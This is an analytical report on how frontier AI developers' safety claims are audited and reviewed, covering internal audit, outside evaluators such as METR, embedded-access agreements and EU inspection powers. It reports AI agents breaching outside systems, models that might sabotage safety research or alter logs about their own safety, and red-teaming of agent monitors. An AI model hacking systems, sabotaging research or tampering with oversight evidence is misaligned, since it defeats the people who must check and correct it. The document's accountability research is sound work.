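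Outside readers can also make records fuller. The PCAOB can fault auditors for thin evidence, which gives them a reason to write more in their working papers. This may partly explain why audits were better where its inspectors had access. Those auditors were examining a client's accounts, not their own employer's work, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that candour depends largely on what the inspector penalises. Auditors will probably record fewer faults if a regulator treats each one as an admission, but a thin report also becomes risky if the regulator questions companies whose audits find nothing while complaints rise.

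### AI developers and legal privilege

At an AI developer, records of faults and corrections would include logs of test trials, reports of failed safeguards and the changes that engineers made afterwards. The experience of nuclear plants and device makers gives little support for withholding such records to protect candour, though developers also object that they need to protect trade secrets. In the invented case, an inspector with the full log would find the 200 discarded trials without reading the internal audit.

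The auditor's suspicion about why staff discarded them is a harder case. It might be both the most useful sentence in the company's files and the one the auditor would be most likely to leave out if a regulator could read it.

Developers also worry about litigants and rivals. Emails from OpenAI's early years became exhibits in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer. A regulator's promise of confidentiality would not have prevented that.

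Companies usually protect themselves by having their lawyers direct the review. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between employees and company lawyers made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege could cover employees' answers to questions in an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. A developer might therefore be able to withhold a lawyer's interview notes about the discarded trials, but it could not make the log privileged by sending the lawyer a copy.

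A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation, but it is less reliable for work the company would have done anyway. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one without a lawsuit, even though a law firm had overseen the work. A developer's routine review of a model before release would be hard to protect for the same reason. FindLaw makes a similar point about environmental audits, adding that involving lawyers in routine ones can raise costs unnecessarily.

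Trying to keep reports privileged can make them worse. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and the investigators companies hire after breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, restricted who inside the company could see the findings, or asked for no written report at all. This is much more direct evidence for the candour argument than the remarks about the FDA's rule. But the main worry was that plaintiffs would obtain the reports, and that worry led companies to keep useful findings from their own staff.

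That suggests protecting an AI developer's internal audits from litigants before protecting them from inspectors. US law similarly keeps material prepared for PCAOB inspections out of civil lawsuits. But protecting AI audits this way could make it harder for people harmed by a model to prove what the developer knew.

None of this evidence comes from AI developers, whose staff may worry more than nuclear engineers do about leaks to competitors, or may be more willing to put objections in writing. The case for reading the full report is strongest where managers have overruled an auditor, because there may be no correction on file and the report may be the only written evidence of the disagreement.

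## What do AI developers check in their own safety documentation?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop Claude and ChatGPT respectively, publish rules on who writes, reviews and approves their safety documents. Both companies have people whose job is to question the evidence, but those people advise the executives who decide on a release, or help to make the decision themselves, so they are not internal auditors of the kind that nuclear operators must have.

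### From the test log to the published claim

OpenAI begins with automated tests, and for each one it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way past refusals. The company treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

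In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that the people who develop a model often also test it, and may play down worrying results because they want to release it quickly. Some developers also have a separate team test the model before release, using prompts the development team has not seen.

The next steps differ between the two companies. The table is based on OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

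| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | In-house experts assess the risks and draft the risk report | Staff compile a report on capabilities and, where needed, one on safeguards |
| Challenge | Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some outsiders too | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews both reports and can ask for more evidence |
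| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from the panel |
| Publication | A redacted risk report that discloses each redaction | Test results and the reasons for release, redacted or summarised where necessary |
| Later checks | A regular internal review, and an outside review of procedure about once a year | Investigation of possible violations that staff report or the company finds |

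The 200 test trials that the hypothetical developer discarded should appear in its internal report on capabilities. OpenAI's staff must include "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation" of the results. If staff considered the discarded trials unimportant and left them out, the panel would have no obvious reason to ask for the log.

Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. This is a strength because a colleague who remembers the discarded trials might notice that the report leaves them out. By contrast, one department at Chubu Electric controlled most of what anyone else knew about the earthquake simulations. But the Anthropic employees who receive the report don't necessarily get the test logs.

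Anthropic's board usually receives the risk report, the decision and the internal feedback only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. But the board must approve it first if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee risk decisions, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

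The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and oversees compliance with it, which is an unusual combination of duties. Anthropic partly offsets this by letting staff report suspected violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. Reports about the officer can go to a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them, which would make it harder for managers to suppress a complaint, as managers at Chubu Electric did in 2019.

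Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also reviews a written safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the argument is good enough.

### Checking an argument instead of a rule

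Developers' safety documents have become harder to audit as developers rely more on arguments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate ones in place. An auditor could compare the required safeguards with those in use. The current version recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

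Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". Anthropic's board has to approve changes, and the company publishes a record of them. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

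OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Frequent changes can make sense when models improve quickly, but an auditor has to determine which rules applied on the day of each decision.

### The case for an internal audit function

Many companies divide responsibility for risk into what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls three lines. The first line is the teams that make the product, who manage its risks from day to day. The second is risk and compliance staff, who support and challenge those teams. The third is internal auditors. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that assessment.

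Under this division, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer act as risk staff. Neither company's published section on internal governance provides for an audit team that reports to the board.

Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find weaknesses that the people running the tests would miss or prefer not to raise. Pausing a model is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The auditors could ask how staff chose which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff were following the safety framework in substance or only completing its formal steps.

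Internal auditors would also help the board, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, its members reportedly believed that he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. The auditors could also receive complaints from staff who are afraid to go to their managers.

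Internal audits have drawbacks. An audit might delay a release by weeks or months if it found a flaw so serious that staff had to repeat their tests. Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, even when the auditors report to the board. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and gaps in technical knowledge can seriously weaken an audit. Chubu Electric's auditors, for example, lacked the expertise to examine technical departments properly.

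Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-managed companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors, so these studies are weaker evidence than the experiments in Gujarat. Schuett concludes that developers should set up an internal audit function now, but that society should not rely on them to do so voluntarily and will eventually need regulation.

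### How the function might work

Gomez and colleagues set out what an internal audit team at a frontier developer could examine:

- The model, including whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves.
- The systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- The company's governance, including who can approve a release or override an objection.

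Auditing governance is the cheapest of these audits and disrupts a release the least, but it can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and written procedures for incidents, but it left a known vulnerability unpatched, which attackers exploited. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it requires scarce specialists, and its findings go out of date as people discover new ways around the safeguards.

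Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. In-house auditors would know the company and could examine its most sensitive material without sending it elsewhere. The specialists would add expertise and some independence. Auditors recruited from the company's safety teams need a cooling-off period so that they do not audit controls they recently designed. Hiring an outside firm for all the work would be quicker and look more independent, but the firm would know less about how the company operates, and the company would have to share more secrets with it.

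Timing is a particular problem because most industries audit high-risk areas only about once a year, whereas developers were releasing major models roughly every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote. An annual audit could fall about three models behind. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, and automated checks of systems such as access controls. A rapid review could still take up about half the time between two releases.

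They do not present internal audit as a replacement for outside review. If a company's own employees do all the work, outsiders may see it as the company judging itself, however good the work is. Internal auditors also cannot make up for missing evidence. An auditor who cannot see technical records can judge whether a safeguard is well designed on paper, but not whether it works, and should tell the board about this limit.

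No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit function dedicated to the safety of its models. Schuett found none in public information, but noted that companies might have one they had not disclosed or might call it something else. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' wider governance or compliance with their own frameworks. Anthropic had already committed in October 2024 to a yearly outside review of procedure.

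Anthropic also has a team explicitly tasked with showing how its methods for making models behave as intended could fail. This work is valuable and closer to a real test than many audits, but it covers only part of what a board would need to know. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has internal auditors too, as is standard at listed companies, but a department that audits accounts and IT systems does not necessarily examine tests for dangerous capabilities.

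### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said a High cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

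OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had included this clarification in the safety report it released with the model. It said indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this.

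The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that it should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

OpenAI applied cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution, without proof that they were necessary, but left out the extra safeguards even though it had no definitive test of autonomy. The framework lists long-range autonomy as an area where OpenAI still needs to develop rigorous tests.

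Much of this dispute is about what a sentence in the framework means, so drafts and internal messages might resolve it, but the full test logs would not. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if the drafts or messages showed that staff had read the rule that way before they knew the model would count as High. An internal auditor could have asked the board to settle the meaning before release.

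### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

A company can test a model without publishing a card, and Google said it had tested its model for safety. But without the cards, outsiders using the models could not check what the companies had found. In both cases, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, the developer decided whether its own commitment applied.

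### Problems that developers disclosed themselves

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website:

- It had completed a round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, without updating the policy.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
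- Tests in one area were not designed to show that a model would remain below the danger threshold after a sixfold increase in scale.

The company said all four problems posed minimal risk. It began tracking the missing techniques and changed the policy to address the other three, for example by allowing six months between tests instead of three.

The missing techniques could have mattered most. One gives the model several attempts at a task and counts the best. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A test that allows one attempt could therefore make a dangerous model look fairly safe. Anthropic's staff had already noted the omission, a weakness in their own evidence, in their internal report on the tests.

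OpenAI also disclosed an unwelcome result in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It had concluded this only the night before, and it paused some of its work on the model. FirstEnergy, by contrast, argued for keeping Davis-Besse running when the NRC asked about cracked nozzles.

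These disclosures are good evidence that internal checks can find real problems and that companies will sometimes act on them, even to their own disadvantage. But outsiders can't tell how many problems the checks miss, because they learn only about those that a company finds and chooses to publish. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI realized its own agents were probably responsible. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal. Some of those tests took place in April, so either Anthropic's staff missed the breaches for months or the company waited to announce them.

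### A figure that outsiders cannot reproduce

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings.

The figure could be accurate, but to check it an outsider would need records of the work, the instructions given to the models that rated it, and the individual ratings. People could then rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, much as engineers in Gujarat remeasured pollution. Without those records, an outsider can only compare Anthropic's published figures with one another.

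These estimates matter because Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger protections once AI can replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or once automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own conclusion about this threshold also helps determine when its risk report must undergo outside review. In February 2026, when an earlier version of the threshold applied, Anthropic said that ruling out that it had been reached required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

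### Comparison with the nuclear failures

None of these cases involves deliberate falsification like that at TEPCO and Chubu Electric. This is only modestly reassuring, because falsification would be very hard to detect from a system card.

Anthropic's yearly outside review will share one weakness of the nuclear audits. Chubu Electric's auditors mainly checked whether staff had followed the rules, and Anthropic's reviewers will similarly look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could confirm that the right people had approved a risk report on time and still miss an error in the report's central figure.

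The evidence on schedule pressure is mixed. Developers have strong reasons to release models quickly, and Google released one before its model card was ready. But Anthropic missed its 2024 deadline because staff took longer to improve the tests, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

AI developers also face a problem that nuclear operators do not, because a model used inside an AI company may be able to alter the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic identifies this risk in its policy, especially once models do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. Those logs could give an inspector a much fuller record than Chubu Electric kept, provided that the models under investigation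 cannot change them.

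## What have AI developers let outside reviewers see by agreement?

AI developers have let some outsiders examine the evidence behind their safety documents under voluntary agreements. The most limited reviews check only whether a company followed its own rules. Under the most extensive agreement so far, outside staff have desks and laptops in the developer's offices.

### Reviews of compliance

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent outside party assess whether a developer is complying with its own safety framework. If OpenAI had commissioned such a review for GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would have had to decide whether the framework required the safeguards OpenAI left out. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. But a review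 costs money and could leak secrets or damage the company's reputation. They think borrowing practices from other industries would only partly solve these problems.

A developer that wanted such a review would still have to decide who does it, what information they see, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, what the company does with the findings, and when the review takes place. Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each question. Two developers could therefore announce compliance reviews that differ greatly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly lets developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them.

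Anthropic's yearly outside review of procedure belongs to this category. A developer can pass such a review with a weak framework.

Developers also let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, offensive hacking and other dangerous capabilities. These testers choose their own methods, which a compliance reviewer does not have to do. However, access to a model alone does not show them how the developer reached its conclusions.

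### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further by letting METR read its unredacted risk reports and publish an opinion on them. METR judges whether Anthropic's evidence supports Anthropic's argument, but doesn't build its own case about the risk. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage human interests on their own initiative, which Anthropic called very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, including written answers and interviews with staff. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Having both drafts also let METR see what would be withheld from the public.

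In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the second version and finds the evidence generally clear but recommends more analysis in places. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the March version in content.

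Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR was criticizing the evidence, so the risk could still have been very low.

That conclusion comes from an updated review, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR advised readers to use its original review, because that review assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This practice is useful because the public can't tell how good the company's own checking was if reviewers publish only their opinion of a corrected document.

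METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. In the second, METR compared the public version with the private version and other internal data, and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the difference.

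On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which no outsider could have included without Anthropic's help.

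Readers cannot check METR's estimate either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that "we redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

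Both reasons are plausible, and no outsider can test either. But Anthropic did not suppress the main finding, even though it came less than two months after the company's chief executive called for slower development and shortly before its planned stock-market debut.

### Six days at OpenAI

The review at OpenAI in August 2026 covered an incident rather than a document. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They worked from seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that extra data can sometimes make up for limited access to a model, but these reviewers also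 had trouble getting complete data.

The researchers had planned to spend two days there. Reuters reports that they spent six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what they had. OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying the transcripts, but the researchers could find the gaps only because the material they already had was detailed enough for them to notice that some was missing.

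OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

The reviewers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

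Other reviews have had narrower technical aims. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood also found new weaknesses. These results are easier to trust than an opinion about risk, because the company can test for itself whether the attacks work.

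METR has also tried to reduce companies' control over what it publishes. Its agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several developers, gave the companies no right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The promise of employee-like access

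On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". The evaluators could watch training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have editorial independence.

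That month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture may be too large to depend on one partner, but it still has something to lose by embarrassing Anthropic.

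Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, also in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. The Accenture appointment would apparently not meet that last condition.

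The companies were more restrictive in private than in public. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, and having company staff watch evaluators as they worked. Such monitoring would make it very hard for an employee to speak frankly.

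Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

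The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October came much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

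Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The team must not share its work with other METR employees, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects. This restriction is a more workable way to address fears of leaks than having a chaperone supervise the reviewers.

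The embedded evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they have a strong need for them. The exclusion of privileged material could matter more, because a developer that had its lawyers direct a safety review could try to withhold the results from the evaluators as privileged.

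Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has the highest level of access.

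Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

### What OpenAI agreed to

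OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods |
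| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

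These projects are technically serious, but none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. METR's scope is also narrower than the survey of misbehaviour it had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. METR's study of Anthropic's pace shows why Slack access can be useful. Its evidence included informal Slack polls in which employees estimated how much AI had sped up their work, and METR could see that the answers, which ran as high as 12 times, were too casual to rely on.

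Apollo's agreement with OpenAI most clearly shows how a developer can restrict interviews when access depends on its consent. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly would have little reason to go to them.

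Suppose an approved engineer at the hypothetical developer told an assessor that staff had written the rule for discarding trials after seeing the failures. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or other evidence, such as the dates in the log, established it. If the company refused to confirm it, the assessor could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but they also let the company keep an accurate remark out of the report.

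OpenAI may also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data look bad. An assessor who cannot see the material will have trouble telling why it was withheld.

OpenAI responded to critics by pointing out that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. It said it expected to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. The relationships may deepen, and a pilot is a reasonable way to start. But in September Altman had promised access like an employee's, and few employees work under these restrictions.

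Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face review, criticised the terms as a retreat from that promise. The dismissals were ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. As thezvi observes, whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with assessors.

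### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
- An internal team that determines whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
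- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The second and fourth layers together would resemble the internal audit function Schuett recommended, if the internal team really reports to the board committee.

The one-page accord does not specify who counts as independent, what auditors must test, what access they need or whether anyone must publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee should do if an auditor reports a serious problem and managers want to release the model anyway. No agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for ignoring the accord.

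Such loose terms are easy to meet. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. That is probably fair, though the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised 17 days before the signing. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time, and California has issued an order on placing verifiers inside AI companies.

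### How far consent can go

Voluntary review has worked better than a sceptic might have predicted. Both leading developers let outsiders study embarrassing incidents, and METR is also investigating Anthropic's breaches of outside systems. METR has published findings that were presumably unwelcome to Anthropic. An agreement can also give experts access to unreleased models within weeks, whereas a law might take years to pass and an agency might struggle to hire people able to use that access.

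The weaknesses of review by agreement mostly come from the reviewers' need for another invitation. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. But it depends on them for access, and the review at OpenAI shows that this can also affect what reviewers write. The effect seems far milder than in Gujarat, but it is harder to measure because nobody outside OpenAI can go back and read the unredacted transcripts.

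A reviewer without legal power is also easier to refuse. Japan's NRA obtained the earthquake contractor's reports by asking, but Chubu Electric knew that an order could follow. If OpenAI had not produced the fuller transcripts, METR and Redwood could only have said so in public. That threat matters to a company that wants to sell shares or persuade governments that it is trustworthy, but much less to one that never invited reviewers.

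We therefore can't infer much from the good results about developers that have not allowed outside review. Companies that refuse it may have more to hide, or may only care more about their trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which.

A developer that agrees to outside review may later change its mind. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro. Such a lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to let fewer outsiders read its records, and Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks.

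## What inspection and audit powers do laws and bills give over AI developers?

The EU's AI Act is the only European or American law on frontier AI in force in December 2026 that gives a regulator specific powers to demand a developer's internal evidence and test its models. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, while California and New York rely mainly on what developers disclose. A bill in Congress would go further than any of these state laws. Neither the laws nor the bill gives officials a general right to walk in and see how a developer works, like the one Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at reactors.

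### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, which it calls providers. Article 53 requires each provider to keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

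Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The additional information is likely to matter more. The hypothetical developer that discarded 200 test trials could answer a request for documentation with a report on only the other 1,000. The Commission could then ask for the full log, because it would be hard to judge without the log whether the developer had tested the model properly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider can face a fine for ignoring a request or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

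These requests go to the provider, so a contractor that ran the tests and kept its own copies would not have to answer them. That could be a serious gap, since contractors held the most useful records at both TEPCO and Chubu Electric.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code (ai-act-law.eu).

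The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, explains what such access can include:

- The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.
- The infrastructure that hosts the model.
- The ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running.
- Every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

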